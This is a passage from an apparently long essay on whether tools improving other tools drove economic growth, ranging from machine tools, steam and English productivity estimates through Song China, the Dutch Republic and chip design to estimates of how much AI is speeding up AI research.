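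Gunmakers faced many of the problems first. Engineers at the Colt revolver works improved the forging of parts in shaped dies, and sewing-machine makers were using the method by 1856. In 1878 Albert Pope built his first bicycle in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Bicycles posed a new problem because ball bearings work well only if the balls are perfectly round and identical. Only grinding could achieve that in hardened steel. Toolmakers also developed lathes for bicycle hubs, and these lathes later shaped parts for locomotives. After 1900 carmakers bought between 25 and 30 per cent of all machine tools.

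Products also helped improve the tools used to make them. Designers of machine tools borrowed mechanisms from cars. One Cincinnati company redesigned the cutters on its milling machines after finding that they broke long before the machines reached full power. Rosenberg's *The Direction of Technological Change* argues that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, namely those that somebody happens to formulate and pursue. When one part fails on a machine that otherwise works, engineers can easily see what to work on next.

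Railways connected machine building to steam. Until about 1840, American machine builders made many kinds of machine for customers close by, because machinery was expensive to move. Once freight became cheaper, a firm could sell one kind of machine over a much larger area. Some of the same workshops also built locomotives, so in this case at least, machine builders helped to improve the transport that had widened their market.

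MacLeod and Nuvolari describe Musson's objection that an independent machine-making trade was already well established in Britain by the early 1840s, when Rosenberg thought it was only emerging in America. Musson still accepted Rosenberg's general account of how the trade developed and why it mattered. Both historians trace who learned what from whom, but they don't measure how much better each tool became as a result. Their evidence therefore establishes that the links existed but leaves the loop gain unknown.

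### English productivity since 1250

Bouscasse and colleagues dated the start of growth from wages and population. In the simplest version of their model,

real wage = constant × productivity ÷ (number of workers)^*α*

More workers on the same land push wages down, and higher productivity pushes them up. The estimate of *α*, which measures how strongly the number of workers affects wages, comes from the Black Death of 1348, which suddenly killed a large part of the workforce. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave an *α* of 0.70. At that value, halving the number of workers raises wages by 62 per cent if productivity doesn't change. Any rise in wages that population doesn't explain then counts as a rise in productivity.

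The wage data are for unskilled building workers. The population figures come from an established national series after 1540 and from village and manor records before then. England had almost the same wages and population in the 1630s as in 1300, so productivity can hardly have changed in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together. The table gives average productivity growth per decade in three versions of the model.

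| Version | Before about 1600 | From about 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Land matters less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Productivity takes 350 years to double at 2 per cent growth a decade, and about 140 years at 5 per cent. Both are much slower than Hanson's 15-year doubling time for industry, because his figure measures total output, which also grew as the economy gained people and capital.

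The three versions differ so much after 1810 because English wages held up while the population grew rapidly. If land stays as important as before, only a huge rise in productivity can explain this. Bouscasse and colleagues instead estimate that land became less important, with 1 per cent more land raising output by 0.54 per cent before 1760 and 0.29 per cent in 1860. In their estimates, doubling the workforce would have cut wages by 38 per cent before the change and by about 27 per cent after it. Coal had begun to replace hay for horses and firewood, both of which needed land. The coal burned in 1850 held 75 times as much energy as all the firewood burned in 1700.

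They credit this change mainly to the steam engine. That is hard to accept for the decades before 1830, because Crafts's horsepower figures show that steam had only just matched water power by then. Coal burned for heat and farming's shrinking share of the economy are more likely causes of the early decline.

The onset date is a fairly loose estimate. The model allows one change of pace between 1550 and 1800, and 1600 is the most likely decade. The simplest version gives a 60 per cent chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680. Bouscasse and colleagues set the other change at 1810 rather than estimating it, so their results can't be used to date the start of the industrial acceleration. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) uses different data, on British output per person since 1500, and finds changes around 1650 and 1830.

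On either dating, productivity was rising well before Newcomen's pump, and long before Wilkinson's boring mill or Maudslay's lathe, so the cycle of steam, coal and iron did not start English growth. It may have kept that growth going. The timing supports this claim best, because steam's contribution and the machine-tool trade both became substantial after about 1830.

Printing may have been part of an earlier loop of tools improving other tools, but nobody has shown that better tools in other trades sped up the improvement of printing enough to sustain a cycle. Printing spread after 1450, books became much cheaper, and more people in England learned to read. Printed knowledge could help people improve almost anything, including presses. Bouscasse and colleagues list printing among the plausible causes of growth, along with the Reformation, skilled refugees and foreign trade.

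### Knowing why things work

The economic historian Joel Mokyr explains lasting growth by a feedback loop between knowing how to make something and knowing why it works. For most of history, people knew how to make many things but understood little about why they worked, so they could improve an invention only by trial and error, and progress soon stalled. An inventor who has some understanding of why an invention works can tell which changes are worth trying. The better techniques that result then give scientists better instruments and new puzzles to study.

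In the file-and-chisel model, this would make diminishing returns less severe and increase how much the tools help improve each other. It would help explain why industrial invention continued when earlier periods of rapid invention had ended.

Steam is a good case for him. Physicists eventually worked out the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

largest share = 1 − (temperature of condenser ÷ temperature of steam)

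Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With a condenser at 40°C, the efficiency limit is 16 per cent for steam at atmospheric pressure. It rises to about 27 per cent at 60 pounds per square inch above atmospheric, the highest pressure Crafts gives for textile mills in 1850, and to about 34 per cent at 200 pounds, the figure for 1900. An engineer can use the formula to see that hotter steam is worth pursuing and to estimate how much efficiency is left to gain.

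Coal was expensive in Cornwall, so engineers there adopted high-pressure steam decades before anyone could explain its advantage. But Crafts writes that much more effort went into high pressure after 1850, when theory explained why it was better. Theory probably helped to keep this improvement going, although it did not start it.

Mokyr also stresses an older change, in which educated Europeans increasingly came to believe that people could improve their lives through science and reason. Bouscasse and colleagues think the timing of this change fits reasonably well with their estimate of when productivity growth began. They add that such theories are difficult to refute with a productivity series, because it is hard to say exactly when they imply growth should have begun.

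### Dear labour and cheap coal

Robert Allen, another economic historian, asks who had a reason to pay for invention. In Bouscasse and colleagues' summary, England had high wages by the eighteenth century because of growth in the seventeenth, and it also had a large coal industry. A machine that replaces one worker and costs £10 a year to own and run saves money where a worker costs £15 a year, but loses money where a worker costs £8. An inventor has little reason to spend years perfecting a machine that few people would buy.

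The steam engine followed this pattern. When it burned 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, it made sense mainly beside a coal mine. Once an engine needed only 5 pounds, its owner could pay six times as much per pound of coal without spending more on fuel. Improvements that began where coal was cheap therefore made steam useful where coal was expensive. Allen's account also explains why so many British inventions saved labour or burned coal.

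French invention is a difficulty for Allen's account, because France did not share Britain's prices. The economists Rosenberger and Hallmann compared the two countries using French patents from 1791 to 1855. Industries with a lot of invention in one country tended to have a lot in the other. Rosenberger also found that invention sped up in both countries at the same time, and argued that only a Europe-wide explanation could account for this. Allen could answer that these records begin after the spinning jenny, the water frame and Watt's engine, and that patent counts don't show which inventions mattered most. His account may explain a few decisive machines but not invention in general.

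Britain's industry still grew faster than France's. In *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2024) found that British inventors worked more in technologies whose advances spread furthest through the network of technologies. They concluded that this explained an important share of Britain's lead, which fits a theory about links among tools. In a later version, they emphasise that British inventors had easier access to knowledge than French ones, which is closer to Mokyr's explanation.

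### Schooling and smaller families

Oded Galor and David Weil begin with Kremer's loop, in which more people have more ideas. They add that faster technical change makes schooling more valuable, because educated people cope better with unfamiliar techniques. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating each for longer. Educated people then speed up technical change further.

In England, the shift to smaller families and more schooling came too late to have started industrial growth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that population growth before 1870 still rose slightly when incomes rose, and that this relationship reversed only in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. School attendance became compulsory in 1880. Galor and Weil can explain why growth did not end when families shrank. Schooling partly made up for slower population growth by making each person more productive,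 both in research and in factories.

### Rival causes and links in one loop

Galor and Weil's explanation hardly conflicts with the others, because the link they describe became strong only after the other causes had been at work for generations. Mokyr and Allen disagree about whether a lack of useful knowledge or a lack of profit limited invention in the eighteenth century. If knowledge was the limit, Europeans would have invented more wherever it spread, regardless of wages, whereas if profit was the limit, they would have invented mainly where prices rewarded it. Both could be partly right, because knowledge affects what people are able to invent and prices affect which inventions they bother to finish.

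The steam cycle also depended on outside demand for coal. Trade increased London's population from 55,000 in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, and a city of that size needed a great deal of fuel. Demand for coal led to deep, wet mines, whose owners became Newcomen's customers. By the middle of the nineteenth century, steam was in turn expanding trade by carrying goods to larger markets. On this account, the tools were a late addition to a wider loop that included trade, cities, prices and science.

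A loop with so many parts can be made to fit almost any sequence of events, so it explains little until someone measures the links. The loop also may not have sustained itself. Philippon finds that productivity has tended to rise by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If American productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year, which was 2.5 per cent at first but 1.25 per cent once productivity had doubled. The yearly gain increased around 1650 and 1830 in Britain, and around 1930 in the United States after the spread of electricity. If he is right, improvements in industrial tools did not make later improvements any larger, and growth stayed fast only because something new raised the yearly gain every century or two.

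### Records that could separate them

Bouscasse and colleagues could estimate the date of the second change from the data, as well as the date of the first. A date near 1760 would fit Allen's explanation based on textile machines, while a date after 1830 would fit one based on railways and machine tools. British figures alone won't separate the effects of railways from those of machine tools, because the two grew together.

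Britain's ban on exporting many machines, which lasted until 1843, offers a better test. Historians could record the number of engineers in foreign workshops and the accuracy, price and output of their machine tools, before and after British machines became legal to buy. If tools strongly helped to improve other tools, workshops that bought the best British ones should afterwards have improved their own designs faster per engineer than similar workshops that did not. If they instead reached the British standard and then returned to their old pace of improvement, the gain was a one-off.

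A useful test of Allen's account would compare districts that had the same access to books and skilled workers but different wages and coal prices. Their inventors should have worked on different problems and changed direction when prices changed. A test of Mokyr's account would compare trades. Engine builders gained a theory of heat around 1850, while many other crafts still relied on trial and error. If Mokyr is right, returns to effort should have held up better among engine builders after that date than in those crafts, even where wages and fuel prices moved the same way.

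## Why most bursts of mutual improvement run out

Long before Newcomen's pump, other economies had bursts of invention that raised output for a century or more and then stopped. In *Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History*, the sociologist Jack Goldstone (2002) calls these bursts *efflorescences*. He describes periods in many preindustrial economies when population, living standards, cities and technology all advanced together. His cases include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China. Song China, a few centuries before the Qing, also fits his description, and it had something close to the British combination of coal and iron.

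### Song China

In the eleventh century, ironmasters in northern China smelted iron with coal because wood had become scarce near their furnaces. The iron went into ploughs, weapons, coins and tools for mines and salt wells. Officials printed farming manuals from woodblocks, and from 1012 they handed out seed for a quick-ripening rice from what is now Vietnam, which helped southern farmers grow two crops a year. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated from tax records that iron output per person rose about sixfold between 806 and 1078. Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese metallurgy, doubts the records support that figure.

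Registered households increased from under 9 million in 1021 to nearly 21 million in 1110, or about 1 per cent a year. Some of the increase came from better record-keeping, but even half that rate would be six times Hanson's average for the farming era.

Output per person rose much less. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry and two colleagues, who built national accounts for China, found that it fluctuated at a high level in this period. In 1127 invaders from the north-east took the capital, Kaifeng, and cut the northern ironworks off from their main market. The Mongol conquests followed in the next century. But the invasions may not be what ended the boom. If output per person had already stopped rising, people were already turning better tools into a larger population, as in the valley with the new plough.

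The loop looks weak. Iron picks helped miners dig the coal that smelted more iron, but more coal doesn't make the picks better. Nobody has shown that the new rice or the printed manuals improved smelting. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, says that explaining modern growth means explaining innovation on a broad front, in energy, materials, transport and the organisation of production and government. A large rise in the output of a few goods, such as iron or cotton, is not enough.

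### The Dutch Republic

In the 1590s Cornelis Corneliszoon built a windmill with a crank that converted the sails' rotation into the up-and-down stroke of a saw. Mills like his cut planks far faster than people could by hand. Dutch shipyards used the planks to build the *fluyt*, a roomy cargo ship with a small crew, and the ships brought back Baltic timber for the sawmills. Other windmills drained lakes to make farmland.

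The population of the northern Netherlands roughly doubled between 1500 and 1650, to about 1.9 million, growing by 0.5 per cent a year. Over the next century and a half it rose by only about a tenth. For Holland, the richest province, the historians Jan Luiten van Zanden and Bas van Leeuwen estimate that output per person grew by about 0.2 per cent a year between 1347 and 1807, which is slow by modern standards but enough to make people roughly two and a half times as rich over the period.

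The Dutch remained among the richest people in Europe through the eighteenth century, so they kept their higher incomes after their faster growth ended. Historians give several reasons for the slowdown, including wars, English and French trade barriers, high taxes, and the growing cost of peat, the main local fuel. Foreign rivals also copied Dutch ships and mills. That ended the Dutch lead, but it can't explain why world growth stayed slow, because copying spreads good tools to more people.

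The Republic also had only about a third of 1 per cent of the world's population in 1650. If each of its people produced three times the world average, it produced about 1 per cent of world output, so even very fast growth there would barely have raised the world total.

The Dutch burst may have been part of a longer period of growth that continued in England. *Another look at the rise of the west but with better numbers*, from The Scholar's Stage, dates the start of a lasting divergence around the North Sea to before industrialisation. Dutch engineers drained English marshes, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity began to rise around 1600.

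A decade or two of fast growth in one country is even weaker evidence that tools are improving one another. *Growth Accelerations* counted more than 80 cases since the 1950s in which a country's growth sped up sharply and stayed faster for at least eight years. These accelerations tended to coincide with more investment and trade and a cheaper currency, and those that followed external shocks tended to fade.

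### Steady growth through electricity and computers

American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, a rate that multiplies it by about 29 in two centuries. Americans adopted electricity and computers during that time, but neither permanently raised the growth rate.

Electricity was a plausible aid cycle. Electric motors drove machine tools, and better machine tools made better motors and generators. Electric furnaces produced the alloy steels that went into turbines and cutting tools. But electricity spread slowly, as steam had. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to supply half. Owners first had to replace buildings designed around one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts.

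The steady average is consistent with two explanations. The loops among electrical tools, and later among computers, may have been too weak or reached too little of the economy to change the growth rate. Or growth might have fallen without them. If it had averaged 1.2 per cent a year over the past century instead of 1.7, Americans would now produce almost 40 per cent less per person.

Roodman points out that accelerating growth is easier to explain than two centuries of steady growth. Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the ultimate source of the steady rate, but American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. If Jones is right, something must have offset this decline. New tools could have, but so could a rising share of people working in research.

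Historians would need to know how growth changed where the new tools arrived late to tell the two histories apart. They could compare towns that got electricity early because they were near a good waterfall with similar towns that had to wait. If electricity kept growth from falling, productivity growth should have fallen in the towns that waited and held up in the others, but if it made little difference, growth should have been similar in both groups. For computers, historians could compare fields of research. If computers slowed the decline, output per researcher should have fallen less in fields that came to depend on them than in fields that hardly used them, after allowing for how fast each was declining before.

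### Designing chips with computers

Computer chips are the clearest modern aid cycle. In the early 1970s engineers drew circuits largely by hand. Today they use software that arranges billions of transistors, simulates the finished circuit and calculates the patterns that machines print onto silicon. That software runs on earlier chips. The cycle is fast. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of roughly 35 per cent a year.

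Keeping up that pace took more and more people. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate that a doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so the figure also reflects money spent on equipment. An earlier version, reported in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), estimated that research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year.

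In the file-and-chisel model, growth stays constant when the growth in effort just cancels the drag left over after the aid. Research effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year while chips improved by 35 per cent, so the leftover drag, *β* − *b*, was 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.19. That figure already accounts for the aid from better computers, because chip designers used them throughout. Since the drag exceeded the aid, the loop gain was below 1. If research effort had stayed at its starting level, the doubling time would have risen from two years to four after about 15 years, and to almost eight after 43.

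More recent data give a similar figure. *GATE* (2025), a model of automation and growth, cites Davidson's 2023 estimate from graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022. In the long run, 1 per cent more growth in research input went with about 5.2 per cent more growth in the computing power a dollar buys (range 4.3 to 7.1). The equivalent for Moore's law is 35 ÷ 6.8, or 5.1. The two studies measure different things over different years, so the close match is partly luck.

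By this standard, chips are unusually easy to improve. Bloom and colleagues estimate a leftover drag of about 3 for American productivity as a whole, about fifteen times the figure for chips and equivalent to a long-run return of only about 0.32. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways of making such estimates. The figure for the whole economy depends on assumptions that the data can't test.

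The wider loop also matters here, because better chips sold well and the sales paid for more engineers. If every 1 per cent improvement in chips brought in 0.19 per cent more research effort, the loop was exactly at the threshold, and chips could keep improving at a constant rate with no other source of effort. We would expect steady growth over several decades in that case, but we would also expect it if effort grew for outside reasons, such as military spending and a growing supply of graduates.

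A different explanation for falling research productivity is that researchers have spread themselves over more products. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product gets the same attention as before and improves at the same rate. This would explain why research effort has risen without faster growth, a puzzle that *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes. Moore's law is evidence against this being the whole explanation, because it tracks one measure of one kind of product, and progress on that measure still came to need far more researchers.

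### Why faster chips did not mean faster growth

For half a century chips improved at 35 per cent a year while the economy grew at its usual rate. The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s how this can happen. If a fast-improving industry's products complement everything else, people spend a growing share of their money on things that improve slowly, such as haircuts and nursing. Total growth then depends increasingly on the slow industries.

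Suppose an industry takes 10 per cent of all spending and improves by 10 per cent a year, while everything else improves by 1 per cent. The table shows growth in total output for three values of the elasticity of substitution.

| Years from the start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 5.6% |

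At an elasticity of 0.5, the industry's share of spending falls to about 1 per cent in 50 years, and its rapid improvement hardly affects the total any more.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for Baumol's effect in data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Prices rose faster than average in the industries with slow productivity growth, and the shift of spending towards them lowered overall productivity growth.

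The middle column is closer to the truth for chips themselves. World sales were about $204 billion in 2000 and $630 billion in 2024, roughly 0.6 per cent of world product in both years. An industry with a constant 0.6 per cent share of spending that improves by 35 per cent a year directly adds only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, and that contribution does not rise over time.

The indirect effects are larger, because nearly every industry uses computers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) includes computing as a separate input to production and shows that exponential growth in computing can make up for its diminishing returns. Each extra unit of computing adds less, but the number of units grows fast enough to keep computing's contribution to growth constant. However, the formula gives computing a fixed weight, which amounts to assuming an elasticity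 of 1 and so rules out Baumol's effect. Even with that effect excluded, computing's contribution to growth does not accelerate.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

All of this assumes that modern growth has a steady percentage rate that new tools might have raised or sustained. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) question that assumption for productivity in *Is Growth Additive?*, which extends Philippon's earlier work on constant yearly gains.

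The test compares two rules for forecasting productivity. Under the exponential rule, next year's expected gain is a percentage of the level already reached, and under the additive rule it is an amount that doesn't depend on that level. Both rules let the trend drift over time. The test uses American data from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942–46. Each rule forecasts productivity ten years ahead from each date, and its score depends on how much probability it gave to the actual result.

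The exponential rule started with a probability of 90 per cent, and the probabilities were deliberately made to respond slowly to new scores. The additive rule stayed near its initial 10 per cent until about the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Its ten-year forecasts were typically off by 0.26, against 0.40 for the exponential rule, on a scale where productivity in 1890 is 1. On the same scale, the estimated yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950.

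After 1950, the additive rule also forecast better in nearly all of the 23 countries they examined. They name Ireland as the exception in the text, but their table of forecast errors shows Greece. The test was inconclusive for China, where growth took off around 1980. In the abstract of a later version, also from 2026, Jones and colleagues limit their strongest claim to the United States, where they now call growth "conditionally additive". *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) cites a study that found a similar pattern in total output, with linear growth in 15 of 20 countries.

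*Report likelihood ratios*, a reply to the first version of Philippon's paper, offers the most specific objection. American data since 1954 favoured the additive rule over the simple exponential rule by about 50 to 1. But percentage growth also became less volatile over those years. The additive rule predicts this, because swings of a constant size shrink as a percentage of a rising level, while the simple exponential rule can't. Once both rules allowed for falling volatility, the advantage dropped to 1.56 to 1, which would move someone from even odds to only 61 per cent confidence in the additive rule.

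Jones and colleagues allowed the size of the swings to change three times, and the additive rule still ended close to 100 per cent. That answers much of the objection, though they used a longer series and sudden changes in volatility instead of a gradual decline. Philippon had also simulated exponential growth to see how often a simpler test would mistake it for additive growth. In about 2 per cent of the simulations, the additive rule beat the exponential one by as much as it had in the real data. Among simulations where growth happened to slow down, the figure was about 4 per cent.

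The additive rule fits longer records less well. With breaks at the dates Philippon chose, *Report likelihood ratios* found that a British series going back centuries favoured exponential growth by 3,742 to 1. The post warns against trusting so extreme a number, since a fault in the fitting could produce it. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the pattern for the twentieth century but objects that the theory doesn't explain when breaks come or how large they are. Philippon suggested that the chance of a break might be fixed at between 0.5 and 1 per cent a year, but to match the very long record, breaks would have to become larger and more frequent.

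Growth could also fall between the two rules, curving upwards more gently than an exponential. Jones and colleagues say they can't reject such models.

If they are right, there is no steady modern rate of productivity growth. Starting from Philippon's 2.5 per cent in 1947, growth would fall to about 0.7 per cent by 2047 unless another break came first. Output per person would grow somewhat faster than productivity, because higher productivity also leads people to accumulate more capital, but its percentage growth rate would fall too. The long American average of 1.7 per cent would then combine stretches of slowing growth with occasional jumps. The American break came as factories were finishing the switch to electric power, which supports the idea that electricity kept growth from falling. Computers did not produce a similar break.

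It would also mean that the loops among industrial tools were very weak. In the file-and-chisel model with constant effort, constant yearly gains require a leftover drag of exactly 1, so if *β* is 1, *b* must be 0. Jones and colleagues similarly infer that *φ*, the exponent on existing ideas, is close to 0. But the number of researchers grew greatly over the period, and if *φ* were 0, yearly gains should have grown with it. Since gains stayed constant, *φ* must be below 0, which is closer to Roodman's −2.

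Hanson could still count industry as a major change because the yearly gains increased, but he could no longer describe it as a growth mode with its own doubling time.

### What stops a burst

Diminishing returns is the explanation with the best evidence. Bloom and colleagues measured diminishing returns in several industries and in the whole US economy, and the blog Nintil describes a 2020 follow-up that found the same pattern outside the United States. The explanation also works for chips, where the aid was strong and the cycle was short. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) presents a serious challenge. It tracks patenting by American firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research effort rose, while firms' growth fell after allowing for the growth in their patents. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, researchers are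 as productive as ever and the problem is in turning ideas into extra output. But firms may have begun to patent smaller ideas, in which case the finding fits diminishing returns well.

The next reason is that a loop can run for decades in a small country or a single industry without changing overall growth. The Dutch Republic and the chip industry both show how small the direct effect can be. Baumol's effect is well documented for the twentieth century, but it can't fully explain why computers failed to speed up growth, because the chip industry kept its share of spending.

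War and conquest are easy to date, which may make them look more important than they were. They destroyed wealth in Song China and much of the Dutch Republic's trade, but Chinese output per person seems to have stopped rising before the invasion. The evidence that shortages of materials such as Dutch peat ended bursts is even weaker, because the shortages coincided with wars, taxes and trade barriers.

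A hard physical limit, which stopped the file and chisel, is the least supported explanation for why these earlier bursts ended. None of them clearly ended because a tool had become as good as it could be. The burst in chips may be the first to end that way, since a chip's smallest parts are now only tens of atoms across.

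## Whether AI that helps build AI is another such loop

Engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones, yet they have needed ever more people to keep up the pace of improvement. AI companies have now extended this cycle. Their models write code, run experiments and help design hardware, which helps the companies build better models.

### From one model to the next

The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the shortest version of this loop. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer) write code, fix research software and run experiments. This work leads to better models, which make better agents. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

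AI can also help build AI by improving chips, though this route is slower. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports OpenAI's claim that AI improved a chip design by up to about 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. That is roughly the gain that four or five months of Moore's law used to bring, and OpenAI still has to get the chips made.

Better models also help build later ones by bringing in revenue, which pays for the chips used in training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with much of the spending running to 2045. But investors also pay for many of the chips, so this link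 depends on their expectations as well as on the models' earnings.

A few experiments leave people out. In one that Huxiu describes, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters, improved for eight consecutive rounds, and gained 6.6 percentage points on maths problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. The eight rounds of improvement form a cycle, but they don't show that the model got better at improving itself.

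### Estimating the loop gain

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, is the most direct attempt to quantify the loop. Without the slower routes through money and data, the paper's loop gain is the product of three quantities.

The first is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms need less computing to train a model of a given ability, and by one estimate their efficiency has tripled each year. Research staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

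The second is how much the models improve when algorithms get better. Cunningham and his co-authors measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many standard tests. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points.

The third is how much one extra point raises research effort. They have almost no data on this, so they can only calculate how large the effect would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

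For a rough comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which gives a loop gain of about 0.6. They think the staff's answers are very likely too high, which would make the true gain lower still. But the gain may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points could hide, and they expect it to grow.

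The threshold also depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the threshold for four of the estimates they cite, with research effort tripling each year in every case.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

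With the last estimate, 9 per cent a point would be enough. If total research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than in the table and the threshold would be higher. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing that runs coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Code is an input to research, and writing eight times as much of it does not necessarily help a researcher learn faster.

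Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work from start to finish under human supervision. The estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI's figures measure success on whole tasks. In September the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), judged the company's results on real research tasks to be flat. OpenAI's later *Research acceleration* shows a rise, though it may not cover the same tasks. It estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code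 for the systems that run finished models.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people produces as much as a full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the newest internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. The companies and questions differ, but a gap this wide is a good reason not to rely on self-reported productivity.

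### Twice the old pace

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

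The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but that figure is a judgement.

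Outsiders can't check the judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

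The published figure is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4. He thinks one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run that brought a one-off jump.

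According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. 80,000 Hours reports that in November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had passed its own threshold of two years' progress in one.

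Even if the doubling is real, the loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. If computing and staff keep growing as before and AI's help causes the whole speed-up, progress settles at 1 ÷ (1 − loop gain) times its old pace. A lasting speed-up of 1.4 times then implies a loop gain of about 0.3, a speed-up of 1.9 times implies about 0.5, and even a threefold speed-up implies only about 0.7. These figures apply only once the pace has settled, because a loop with a gain above 1 would also pass through a speed-up of 1.9 times as it accelerated.

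A single improvement in researchers' tools is a less likely explanation for the speed-up since October 2025. If the return to research is 1, a one-off doubling of research effort would double the pace of algorithmic progress, but the pace would fall back to 1.2 times its old level within a year. The speed-up has lasted about a year, so AI's help has probably kept growing.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling research work, because AI does not directly supply more chips. Computing for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, making overall progress 1.9 times as fast would have required about a 30-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, up from threefold. A speed-up of 1.4 would have required an eight- or ninefold gain. I find the smaller figure easier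 to believe, though the index may also have stopped tracking computing and algorithms as it used to.

### Easy improvements first

The loop could still run out of improvements that AI can make. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot would pick a lot of apples at first, but people would then have to pick the rest.

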